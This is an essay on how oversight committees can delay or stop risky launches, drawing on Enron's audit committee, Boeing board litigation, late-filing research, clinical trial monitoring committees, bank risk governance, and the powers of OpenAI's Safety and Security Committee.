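Enron's audit committee heard both a warning and an endorsement from the company's auditor, and gave more weight to the endorsement. That was understandable, since an auditor who thinks the accounts are wrong is supposed to refuse to approve them. A safety committee could easily face the same situation if its evaluators called a result worrying but still supported the launch. It would need to ask which of their judgments another competent evaluator might reject.

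### Fifteen minutes on the partnerships

Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, wanted to run two private investment funds, LJM1 and LJM2, that would do business with Enron. The funds could take assets and debts off Enron's books and make its results look better. Fastow would be on both sides of every deal, which Enron's code of conduct prohibited unless the company waived the rule.

The full board agreed to the first waiver in June 1999, in a one-hour telephone meeting that also covered a stock split, a corporate jet and a power plant. Directors had received the papers by fax three days earlier. The quarter ended two days after the meeting, and Enron wanted the first deal in place by then. When the board approved LJM2 that October, Merrill Lynch released the fund's offering document the next day, so Fastow had evidently not planned for a refusal. The board had formal authority over the funds,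 but by the time it met, a refusal would have disrupted plans that were already well advanced. An AI company that books its launch event before the safety committee meets puts its directors in a similar position.

As a safeguard, the board told the audit committee to review the LJM deals every year. In February 2000 the committee got a single sheet listing eight deals, each described in ten words or fewer, and spent 15 to 30 minutes on it with the chief accounting officer. A year later it spent about as long on twelve deals, at most two and a half minutes each. The members never asked to see the approval form for any deal, though most forms were only a few pages long. The second list named four transactions called Raptors, worth $127 million together, but directors later said they had known of only three.

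### The directors' reply

All 13 directors denied that the board had failed. They said that they had asked questions and reasonably relied on management, Andersen and Enron's law firm, and that these parties had hidden the problems from them. Herbert Winokur, who had chaired the finance committee, testified that a director's role is by nature a "part-time job".

The Enron board's own inquiry into the partnerships, usually called the Powers report, supports part of this defense (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002, *Report of Investigation*). Winokur's committee had approved deals under review, so he left the board's conduct for Powers and Troubh to assess. Their chapter on it, reprinted in *Enron* (Baird and Picker, 2002), lists five ways the committees lacked important facts. For example, the first list of deals omitted two of the ten. Fastow told directors to expect LJM2 to return about 18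 percent, then showed its investors a projection of 51 percent. By February 2001, two of the Raptors owed Enron about $175 million more than they could pay, and apparently nobody told the committees.

Andersen's omission was the most troubling. On February 5, 2001, 14 of its partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, and spent much of the time on Fastow's conflict of interest. They reportedly decided to suggest that a special committee of directors review the LJM deals. A week later, two of those partners attended an audit committee meeting, and the committee reportedly also met with Andersen without managers present. The Powers inquiry found no evidence that the partners raised the matter, and according to the minutes, Duncan reported no material weaknesses. But the inquiry had no subpoena power and Andersen's staff refused interviews, so its account may be incomplete.

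An auditor who can speak in private sessions still needs a reason to do so. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting. In March 2001, at Enron's request, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his oversight role, and the directors said they never heard about it. Senator Susan Collins asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known an auditor to admit being too close to management. He replied that such auditors "would not last very long". A safety committee should therefore want to know whenever the company replaces an evaluator, and why.

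The directors also failed to get facts they could have demanded. In October 2000 the finance committee asked for a review of Fastow's income from the funds. Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the compensation committee, twice asked a company official for executives' outside earnings. He didn't name Fastow because he didn't want to start gossip. He got nothing and stopped asking. A year later, after press reports, Fastow told him the figure was $45 million, and LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes. None of the audit committee members the subcommittee interviewed had ever telephoned Andersen.

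Something similar happened after an Enron employee, Sherron Watkins, wrote to Lay in August 2001 that she feared the company would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". On October 8 the audit committee heard about a letter from an anonymous employee. Enron's *Agenda Meeting of the Audit and Compliance Committee* (2001) lists ten items for that meeting, including physical security. The law firm said its preliminary inquiry had found nothing worth pursuing. The outside directors did not see the letter, and none asked who had written it.

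The reply is right about particular facts, but it isn't a complete defense. The board could have refused to let Enron do any more business with the funds until Fastow disclosed his income. To do that, it only needed to notice that nobody had told it how much he earned.

### Boeing before the crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after flight control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety.

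Delaware law requires directors to try in good faith to set up a system that reports the company's central risks to the board, and not to knowingly ignore its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court let shareholders sue the directors of an ice cream maker whose board had no system for monitoring food safety (discussed in Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight*).

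Morgan Zurn, a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, allowed the claim against Boeing's directors to proceed in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). A student summary, Case Briefs Co's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, sets out the main facts. None of the board's five committees was responsible for overseeing airplane safety, and none of their charters mentioned it. Safety was not a regular item at board meetings. Management left it out of periodic reports, and when executives did write to directors about safety crises, they mostly discussed the effect on the business. Neither Boeing's internal Safety Review Board nor employees with complaints had a way of reporting to the directors.

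Enron's audit committee had reporting channels but used them badly. At Boeing, an engineer with concerns had no way to raise them with the board, so more independent directors would have made little difference.

These facts come from a ruling on whether the case could proceed, a stage at which a judge assumes that the shareholders' allegations are true. According to Weil Gotshal (2021), the court could draw on 44,100 company documents, and it inferred that what they didn't record hadn't happened. The directors objected in *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification* that the court had seen only a partial record. JD Supra reports that the parties settled for $237.5 million, so no trial tested either version.

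The shareholders had sued on Boeing's behalf, for Boeing's losses. Fortune (2021) reports that Zurn acknowledged that the primary victims were the passengers and their families, but said that corporate law also recognizes the company and its stockholders as victims. The duty of oversight is therefore not well suited to AI safety, since shareholders may have no loss to sue over if a dangerous launch hurts the public but makes the company money.

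### The safety committee and the door plug

After the crashes, Boeing created an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors. In the settlement, it promised to have at least three directors with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026).

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that factory workers had removed the plug for a repair and refitted it without the bolts that held it in place. Nobody had made the required record of the removal. The board blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and oversee its workers adequately. A separate expert panel advising the aviation regulator reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over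 safety culture.

Shareholders sued again, and this time they lost. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026), Zurn found that the board paid attention to safety and received many reports about it. She dismissed the case with prejudice, so the shareholders can't bring the same claims again (Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, 2026). Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) adds that the board had agreed to slow production for quality and safety. This is the closest thing in the two cases to delaying a launch, and it suggests that a well-informed board will sometimes accept a commercial cost. But the court was deciding whether the directors had acted in bad faith, which is a much easier test to pass than whether their oversight worked.

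Boeing's directors could not have learned about the missing bolts from more reports, because nobody had recorded that the door plug was removed. Similarly, if an AI safety committee sees only test results, and a team changes a model after testing without logging the change, the committee will read an accurate report about an earlier version of the model. To catch this, someone like an internal auditor has to check whether staff follow the testing procedure.

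The table marks the three conditions in each case.

| | Independence | Expertise | Information access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron's audit committee | Weak: three of six members had financial ties | Present | Partly missing: warnings arrived, but insiders withheld facts and members didn't press for them |
| Boeing's board before the crashes | Present on paper: nearly all were outsiders | Doubtful: Boeing later promised directors with safety expertise | Missing |
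| Boeing's board and safety committee after 2019 | Present on paper | Present on paper | Present, except for work that nobody recorded |

### What the two cases can't show

Reports like these are useful for showing how a committee fails. The Enron documents show, almost step by step, how a committee with two trained accountants came to spend a few minutes on deals that helped to ruin the company. But such reports can't show how common these failures are, because a committee that quietly makes a finance chief drop his plan doesn't prompt a Senate hearing. The same problem will affect what the public learns about failures at AI developers.

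Suppose 900 of 1,000 audit committees spend 15 minutes reviewing deals with insiders, and the other 100 spend a whole day. If the extra time makes no difference and 2 percent of companies in each group collapse, investigators who examine the 20 collapses would find a hasty review in 18 of them. They would probably blame the haste, because they would not see the 882 companies that had equally hasty reviews and survived.

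Hindsight also makes it hard to judge what Enron's directors should have noticed. The subcommittee's chart of more than a dozen red flags over three years looks damning, but the directors saw them one at a time, among many other papers and mostly while the company appeared to be thriving. Experts told the subcommittee that they would have rejected Fastow's funds, but they already knew that Enron had collapsed. An email from May 1999 is better evidence because it was written before the board had approved any of the funds. In it, Benjamin Neuhausen, an accounting specialist at Andersen, asked why any director "in his or her right mind" would approve such a scheme. The email shows that someone could see the danger at the time, although Neuhausen worked for the auditor and his email did not go to the board.

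The two Boeing rulings are also harder to compare than they look. After the first one, Weil Gotshal advised directors to monitor safety and to document their monitoring in a form they could show to shareholders. A board that followed only the advice about documentation would still look much better in court. Boeing's oversight probably did improve after 2019, but its directors had good reason to improve their records faster.

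## Committees with power to delay or stop in other fields

Boeing's directors agreed to slow production for safety, but boards rarely leave such clear evidence that they accepted a delay. Most research on audit committees examines whether the accounts were right, and a committee can get the accounts right without making the company miss a deadline. The closest evidence on delay comes from companies that file accounts late, drug trials that a committee can stop early, and banks whose risk officers try to restrain traders.

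### Missing a filing deadline

An American listed company must file its annual report within 60 to 90 days of the end of its year, depending on its size, and each quarterly report within 40 or 45 days. A company that can't meet a deadline must file Form 12b-25, also called Form NT for "non-timely", no later than one day after it. On the form, management explains the delay and states whether it expects to file within the grace period of 5 days for a quarterly report or 15 for an annual one.

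According to *SEC Filings, Regulatory Deadlines, and Capital Market Consequences* (Bartov and Konchitchki, 2017), the SEC grants the extension automatically, without judging whether a company's reason for filing late is good enough. A company that files within the extension counts as on time. A company that misses the extended deadline can't use a quick procedure for selling new securities for at least a year, and it may breach the terms of its loans. Stock exchanges usually start to remove a company only when it is at least six months late.

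A short filing delay carries almost no formal penalty, but share prices fall when a company announces one. Bartov and Konchitchki studied 2,115 companies that filed late for the first time, for periods ending between 2000 and 2008. Over the five days around the notice of late filing, share prices fell relative to expectations by 2.93 percent for quarterly reports and 1.96 percent for annual ones. The average company was worth $1.1 billion, so the loss comes to roughly $20 million to $30 million. Prices fell even when management promised to file within the grace period. Investors had reason to doubt that promise, since half of the companies that made it for a quarterly report broke it, as did 23 percent of those that made it for an annual report.

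These figures probably overstate how much the delay itself lowers share prices, because investors also learn from the notice that something may be wrong. Late filers typically lost money in the following two quarters. About 16 percent left their stock exchange within two years for reasons other than a merger, compared with 7 percent of companies generally. Some of the fall in share price would have happened anyway once the bad news was out. If an AI company announced a safety delay, investors might likewise react more to the danger it had found than to the lost weeks, but a director could not separate the two reactions by watching the share price.

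Stricter checking seems to delay mainly companies with weak controls. First-time late filings in Bartov and Konchitchki's sample rose from 165 in 2003 to 378 in 2004, when the SEC began to shorten its deadlines and auditors first had to report on internal controls. Impink and colleagues (2012), in *Did Accelerated Filing Requirements and Sox Section 404 Affect the Timeliness of 10-K Filings?*, tried to separate the effects of these two changes. They found no link between the shorter deadlines and late filing, and the new rules on controls didn't slow companies whose controls worked. But about half of the companies with material weaknesses in their controls filed late, though these companies may have been slow all along. A good launch review would similarly delay mainly the models with problems.

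A public reason for a delay is useful only if it is true. In April 2021 the SEC charged eight companies that had filed the form without disclosing that they were correcting earlier accounts, according to the law firm Olshan's note *The SEC Reminds Public Companies That All…*. Investors also seem to dislike vague reasons. Impink and colleagues found that share prices fell 1.44 percent when the notice gave no meaningful explanation.

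None of this shows that an audit committee insisted on a delay, because the form doesn't record whether the committee demanded more time, the auditor did, or the finance staff fell behind. Research on committees and timing often treats speed as a good sign. *A Broader Perspective on the Connection Between Audit Committee and Audit Report Lag*, which covers large British companies over nine years, found that independent committees were associated with faster audits, but only at relatively profitable companies with highly independent boards. Schmidt and Wilkins (2013), in *Bringing Darkness to Light*, likewise counted faster disclosure about restatements as an improvement. A fast audit can also be careful, because messy records slow an audit down. But a committee that helps a company finish on time may never have had to choose between meeting the deadline and allowing more time for the audit.

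### Announcing profits before the audit is finished

Companies also avoid that choice by announcing their annual profit before the audit is complete. The announcement is a press release, often issued weeks before the full report is filed, and no rule requires the audit to be finished by then. *Non-Audit Services and the Timeliness and Reliability of Earnings Announcements* (Hogan, Nessa and Schroeder, 2019) reports that most companies still waited for the audit before 2004. New auditing standards then made audits take much longer, and most companies stopped waiting. About 70 percent now announce before the date of the audit report, by about 16 days on average.

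When the checks took longer, most companies went ahead without waiting for them, which is a discouraging precedent for AI. An AI company facing longer safety evaluations could likewise announce a launch date or give some customers early access while the tests were still running.

Earnings announced before the audit is complete are less reliable. Hogan and colleagues cite work by Bronson and others showing that companies that did not wait for the audit were more likely to revise their announced figures, and that investors reacted badly to the revisions. Marshall, Schroeder and Yohn (2019), in *An Incomplete Audit at the Earnings Announcement*, also link early announcement to lower-quality reporting. In their data, investors reacted less to good news and more to bad news when the audit was incomplete.

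The extra errors at companies that announce early tend to appear in the parts of the accounts that auditors check last, which suggests that the early announcement itself weakens the final checks. If the link existed only because careless companies announce early, the errors should appear throughout the accounts.

Bhaskar, Hopkins and Schroeder (2019), in *An Investigation of Auditors' Judgments When Companies Release Earnings Before Audit Completion*, found that once a company had announced its profit, auditors came under pressure to adopt management's goals and became less likely to recommend a correction. The effect disappeared when the audit committee was actively involved in accounting issues and contacted the auditors on its own initiative, which the study says most committees don't do. This finding is among the most direct evidence that a committee can protect the people doing the checks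 from deadline pressure. A safety committee could do the same with little effort by calling the evaluators itself once the company has told customers when to expect a model.

Another remedy is to start the checks earlier. In 30,610 annual records from 2003 to 2015, Hogan and colleagues found that companies that bought more tax services from their auditor announced earnings sooner, with more complete audits and fewer revisions. They attribute this to auditors learning about important transactions earlier in the year through tax work. The benefit was concentrated among the heaviest buyers of these services and disappeared in later years as purchases fell. Outside evaluators who see a model during training might similarly finish before launch week. But Enron's auditor also knew its client well and earned more from consulting than from the audit, so early access is safer if the evaluators don't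 depend on the company for other work.

### A committee that knows more than the sponsor

A data monitoring committee reviews the results of a clinical trial while the trial is running. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024) describes it as an independent body, set up by the trial's sponsor, that recommends whether to continue, modify or stop the trial. The sponsor is usually the company developing the drug.

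Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains that American regulations require such a committee only for emergency studies on patients who are too ill to consent. For other trials, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers non-binding advice, including the draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), which helps sponsors decide when a committee would be useful. Many sponsors set up committees without being required to, as AI companies have done.

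In a typical large trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug, and the sponsor's managers don't see results broken down by group. A statistician from outside the sponsor's team prepares those results for the committee. The members may first discuss recruitment and data quality with the sponsor's staff, who then leave before the members compare deaths and side effects in the two groups. The committee usually tells the sponsor only what it recommends, because even a hint about the numbers could change how the sponsor runs the trial.

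The sponsor has formal authority because it makes the final decision. But the committee has much of the real authority, because it has seen the results and the sponsor hasn't. Audit committees and AI safety committees are normally in the opposite position.

The committee also works from stopping rules that the sponsor and its statisticians write before anyone sees results. One reason is that repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a committee stops the trial whenever the difference between the groups is so large that it had only a 5 percent probability of arising by chance. The committee would mistakenly stop 5 percent of such trials if it checked once, and about 14 percent if it checked at five evenly spaced points. Stopping rules therefore often require very strong evidence early in a trial and less later. They may also require less evidence to stop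 for harm than for benefit. Members can still depart from the rules if something unexpected happens.

DAMOCLES, a British research project on these committees, published a model charter in 2005 that each committee can use to settle in advance what information it will see, how it will reach decisions and whom it will tell. A safety committee could settle the same points months before a launch, before anyone knows which answers would be convenient.

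A trial of torcetrapib, a drug that Pfizer hoped would prevent heart attacks, shows how quickly a committee's recommendation can take effect. About 15,000 patients took an established cholesterol drug, and half of them also took torcetrapib. On November 30, 2006, Pfizer's executives were telling investors about their plans for torcetrapib. Two days later, the company learned that the trial's monitoring committee recommended stopping, because 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group. If torcetrapib made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1 percent of the time. Pfizer stopped the trial that day and abandoned the drug, on which it had spent roughly $800 million. Its shares fell by about 10 percent on the next trading day.

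Pfizer would have found it very hard to refuse the advice to stop, because an independent group had counted the deaths and Pfizer would have been knowingly exposing patients to danger if it continued. One famous case can't show how often sponsors follow less clear-cut advice.

AI companies can copy only part of this arrangement. In a drug trial, deaths are easy to count, and random assignment makes it fairly clear what caused a difference between groups. A safety evaluation is meant to predict harm that hasn't happened, so its pass mark depends much more on judgment. An AI company also can't be kept from the results as a drug company can, because its engineers have the model and can run similar tests. The company could still have outside evaluators send their results to the safety committee and management at the same time, which would at least prevent executives from preparing their reply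 before the directors had seen the problem.

### Strong risk officers and expert directors

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks had to decide how much to restrain people who were making money. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, a manuscript of a paper published the next year, studied 72 of the largest American bank holding companies, which own banks. They built an index of how strong each one's risk management was. Four of its six parts concern the chief risk officer, the executive responsible for risk across the whole bank:

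- whether the bank had one
- whether the officer held executive rank
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's

The other two parts are whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

The study's measure of danger is tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5 percent of trading days. Tail risk averaged 4.7 percent. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, its tail risk the next year was about 13 percent lower, or roughly 4.1 percent instead of 4.7. That estimate compares each bank with itself over time. Comparing different banks gives a smaller reduction of about 5 percent. Banks with a higher index before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher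 profits during it.

A bank that becomes more cautious may both strengthen its risk officer and cut its risks, which would produce the same pattern. Ellul and Yerramilli tested for this and concluded that it couldn't explain the whole result, though they thought it explained some. The index also combines measures of the officer and the committee, so it can't show that the committee helped. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, including those that did badly, so the officer's standing may have mattered more than having the position.

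Banks with the worst share price falls during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management than other banks over the following decade, and they didn't strengthen it any faster. They don't seem to have learned much from the crisis, and an AI company that has a near miss may not reform its oversight either.

The evidence on expert directors is less encouraging. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis and performed worse during it. An October 2010 draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking and Performance?*, counts directors as experts if they worked at a financial institution, had a finance job elsewhere, taught a subject such as finance or accounting,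 or invested professionally. On average, about a quarter of independent directors in the draft qualified, though the published figure may differ.

In the draft, bank stock prices fell by about 40 percent on average during the crisis, and by about 5 percentage points more at banks whose proportion of experts was one standard deviation higher. Adjusting for property loans and similar exposures removed this difference across all the banks, but not among the larger ones. Larger banks with more experts also held less capital to absorb losses. Banks with more experts had higher stock returns in 2006, so the experts may have looked like good directors at the time.

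Minton and colleagues found no sign that powerful chief executives had chosen the experts to approve risky plans. In a 2011 summary of the research, they suggested two other explanations without testing them. The experts may have been too comfortable with complicated investments because they were used to them, or they may have understood that shareholders gain from risk when somebody else bears part of the loss.

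Suppose a bank has $5 million from shareholders and $95 million in deposits that the government insures. Cautious lending will leave it with $101 million. A riskier plan will leave it with either $115 million or $80 million, with equal probability. Ignoring interest, the cautious plan leaves shareholders with $6 million, while the risky plan leaves them with $20 million or nothing, an average of $10 million. But the risky plan leaves the bank with only $97.5 million on average, and half the time the government has to cover a $15 million loss.

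In this example, a director who understands the numbers and is loyal to shareholders will choose the risky plan, while a less expert colleague might reject it because it looks frightening. Expertise makes the decision worse for the public here because the director uses it to serve the people who gain from the risk. Such a director can be completely independent of management, since the usual tests cover ties to the company and its executives but not whose losses the director will consider. On an AI safety committee, an expert who cares mainly about investors could be the member who argues most convincingly for launching on time.

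Familiarity may be a problem even without shareholders who want more risk. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, studied 200 German cooperative banks, which belong to their members instead of stock market investors. Banks with more financial expertise on their boards took more risk and performed no better. They attributed this to overconfidence among the entrepreneurs on these boards.

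The evidence on board independence is mixed. In Minton and colleagues' draft, banks with more independent boards had less volatile share prices. But Becht, Bolton and Röell (2011), in *Why Bank Governance is Different*, reviewed evidence that banks with less independent boards lost less on average. Becht and colleagues agree with Ellul and Yerramilli about strong risk officers. A risk officer's expertise may not be interchangeable with an expert director's, because the officer works on the problem every day and the director visits a few times a year.

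Requiring banks to have a risk committee doesn't seem to have made them safer. Of 61 large American banks in 2006, 24 had a separate board risk committee, and they got through the financial crisis no better than the others. In 2010 Congress required large banks to have one. Banks that added a committee only because of the law didn't become measurably less risky, while those that had chosen to have one, and staffed it with people who understood risk, had fewer bad loans. As with audit committees, the banks that chose to have one may have been more careful to begin with.

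### What happens if the committee can't decide

The bank evidence suggests that a committee can have independence, expertise and access to information and still favor speed. The procedures in clinical trials and financial reporting make decisions less dependent on members' courage and judgment when they decide.

Rules written in advance make a refusal less personal. When a model misses an agreed limit, a committee member can ask the chief executive to keep to that limit instead of challenging him on her own judgment.

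The default, meaning what happens if nobody acts, matters most when committee members are unsure. A company can't file a proper annual report without the auditor's opinion, so an unfinished audit automatically delays the report. A drug company can't sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, but a trial of the drug continues unless someone stops it. A profit announcement goes out on schedule even if the audit is unfinished, and companies have stopped waiting for the auditor to finish before making one.

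The earlier worked example, in which a delay causes a loss of 1 unit and an unsafe launch a loss of 20, shows how much the default can matter. Out of 1,000 models, the evaluation flagged 121, of which 24 were unsafe. Suppose the committee can't agree about a quarter of the flagged models before their launch dates. If the default is to launch, about 30 disputed models go out, and the 6 unsafe ones cause a loss of 120 units. If the default is to wait, the same 30 models are late, for a loss of 30 units. The smaller loss comes from the default alone, since the members are no better informed or braver in the second case. Waiting by default also removes executives' reason to withhold a test result, as discussed earlier.

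Nobody sees the accident a delay prevented, but a public record of delays could at least let directors get credit for holding back a model for a stated reason, and outsiders could use it to judge the committee. However, share prices fall when companies announce that they will file reports late, even for delays that the SEC treats as harmless. A company that must publish every safety delay will therefore want to have fewer of them, and the easiest way is to stop calling them delays. Keeping launch dates private until the tests are finished would be an improvement, but the company could instead loosen the tests.

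## What AI labs' safety committees can do on paper

Charters, contracts and company policies determine whether a launch has to wait for a safety committee. OpenAI's committee is the best documented, because two state attorneys general negotiated its powers and published the terms. Most other labs have published much more about how they test models than about who can stop a launch.

### How OpenAI's committee gained its powers

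OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, soon after the company began training a new frontier model. The nine original members were four directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, and five senior employees, such as the head of security (OpenAI, 2024). Six of the nine therefore worked for the company, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. It would have failed any modern test for an audit committee, but it was probably well informed because the people in charge of safety work sat on it.

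In September 2024 OpenAI gave up that inside knowledge to make the committee independent. The new committee had four outside directors: Kolter, as chair; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI promised them regular reports on models before and after release, and contact with its safety and security teams. It also gave the committee the power, "along with the full board", to delay a launch.

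That phrase is ambiguous. If the committee and the board can each delay a launch, three of the committee's four directors can stop a model. If both have to agree, the rest of the board, including Altman, can overrule them. In a February 2025 summary of its safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) left out the full board and wrote that the committee "has the authority to delay a release". A board resolution dated September 15, 2024 defines the committee's authority and would presumably settle the question, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates who monitor OpenAI's nonprofit, was still asking the company to publish it.

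OpenAI then needed permission to restructure. Its first plan would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, in this case all of humanity. She and California's attorney general reviewed the plan for about a year. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to a revised version, in which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a new for-profit company, OpenAI Group.

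The conditions are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). These matter most for the committee:

- It belongs to the foundation's board, not the company's.
- It can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
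- A contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- On those subjects, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- Its chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- The company must give the foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

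The power to go beyond the thresholds is valuable because OpenAI writes them, and a committee that could act only when a model crossed one would depend on the company's own standard of danger. The rule about stockholders addresses the problem in the earlier bank example, where a director's loyalty to shareholders hurt the public.

An attorney general can also enforce these terms on the public's behalf, whereas only shareholders were suing in the Boeing cases. A San Francisco court can hear disputes over the California agreement, and neither side can end the agreement alone. But an attorney general has to learn about a problem before acting. OpenAI must give notice before it materially changes the committee's authority, but no term specifically requires it to report that it released a model over a member's objections.

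OpenAI has not explained publicly what counts as a "safety and security" matter. A decision to release a dangerous model surely does, but a decision to give testers two weeks instead of four might count as a scheduling matter, even though it could affect safety just as much. The contract that creates the approval right probably defines the term, but only the attorney general is entitled to a copy. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose the wording and whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

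### Approval or oversight

OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, describes a weaker role for the committee than the agreements do. A group of senior employees called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI says these recommendations range from approving a launch to asking for more tests. Company leadership then accepts or rejects them, and the board committee "provides oversight of these decisions".

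On this description, executives decide and the launch goes ahead unless the committee intervenes. An approval right suggests the opposite default, in which the launch waits until the committee agrees. In the earlier example with 1,000 models, that difference accounted for 90 units of harm. The California agreement calls the approval right "consistent with current practice", so the committee may already have been approving launches in 2025, even if the policy implied otherwise. An outsider reading both documents can't tell what happens if the committee hasn't decided by launch day.

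The most likely reason for the mismatch is that the policy dates from April 2025, six months before the agreements. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that the policy still didn't mention the committee's power to halt a release, or that OpenAI now consists of a foundation and a company. OpenAI had said the previous month that it would revise the policy after a serious security incident.

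OpenAI has published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. Not For Private Gain describes the newer document as a watered-down version because it lacks some of the older one's commitments, such as stopping development when a model reaches the most dangerous level of ability. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, so a company has an obvious reason to promise less in the document that can get it fined. But investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so a $1 million fine would not by itself hold back a launch.

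### Two boards with nine directors in common

The foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. This is a very strong power on paper, but nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so to use it they would have to vote to remove themselves or fellow board members.

OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, since directors who serve on both boards hear about the business directly. They also have to change how they think during a meeting, because they can consider what investors want when they discuss a product's price but not when they discuss its safety. Choosing a launch date involves both commercial and safety questions. The California agreement requires these directors to take yearly training on their duties, which OpenAI's own chief compliance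 officer helps provide.

The committee's members have less protection than its powers do. The agreement named Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring, but it doesn't say how long he must stay or stop the board from replacing him with another foundation-only director. OpenAI could therefore change who sits on the committee without changing its authority.

Many directors also have a commercial interest in OpenAI's success. Not For Private Gain counted such ties for six of the ten people on the foundation's board in September 2026. For example, board chair Bret Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and the two directors who joined in July run banks that are OpenAI customers. Of the committee's four members from 2024, only D'Angelo is among the six. His company, Quora, runs a chatbot service that is a major OpenAI customer. *OpenAI Report Card*, an unsigned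 campaign page from October 2026, says he also owns part of Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreements.

The fee ban that applies to audit committees probably wouldn't cover D'Angelo's tie to OpenAI through Quora, because the money goes from his company to OpenAI. He might still be reluctant to delay a model that his own product needs. The agreement requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board judge which relationships could compromise their independence. This is much like the old stock exchange rule that the Blue Ribbon panel criticized in 1999 for relying on the board's opinion. The only independence requirement for the safety committee itself is that its chair can't sit on the company's board.

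The foundation has a financial interest too. It held 26 percent of the company at the restructuring, worth about $130 billion, and will receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. A delay that lowers the share price therefore leaves the foundation with less money for charity. A well-meaning director could justify a launch to herself by thinking of the medical research it would pay for. The agreement seems to forbid that reasoning, since the foundation is itself a stockholder, but nobody can check whether a director used it.

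### A new member and no known staff

The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the foundation's board. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who also joined the safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

Christiano is close to the kind of expert that audit committee research favors. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and has since evaluated frontier models for the US government. He still advises the government, but in that role takes no part in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations. He had been away from OpenAI for about five years, roughly as long as the Blue Ribbon panel wanted former employees to wait before joining an audit committee.

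Christiano also seems willing to count the harm to outsiders. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three, which he stressed were rough personal estimates. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. He would push the committee toward a strong bias against approval, which produces demanding tests in Gregor and Michaeli's model. But if the other four members have stayed, he has only one vote in five. He was encouraged by how seriously they took the problem, and he asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behavior they could verify.

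His appointment gives the committee two members who could tell a weak evaluation from a strong one, because OpenAI had already appointed Kolter for his research on AI safety and on testing how robust models are. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the new appointment the bare minimum, which is accurate as a count of directors but understates the change to the committee.

Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told LAist that the committee is meant to play a "pretty active role" under the restructuring deal. Part-time directors will struggle to do that without staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help oversee the company. The foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive six months later. When a lawyer asked Taylor in court in May 2026 about staff for safety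 research, he replied that the company "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a grantmaking organization.

The committee could learn much more if it had staff. The director in the earlier example spent 40 hours on each of three models a year. One full-time analyst working 1,800 hours a year could spend 600 hours on each model, and could be on site when a test went wrong. The foundation already has a contractual right to this kind of help, so it mainly needs to request it.

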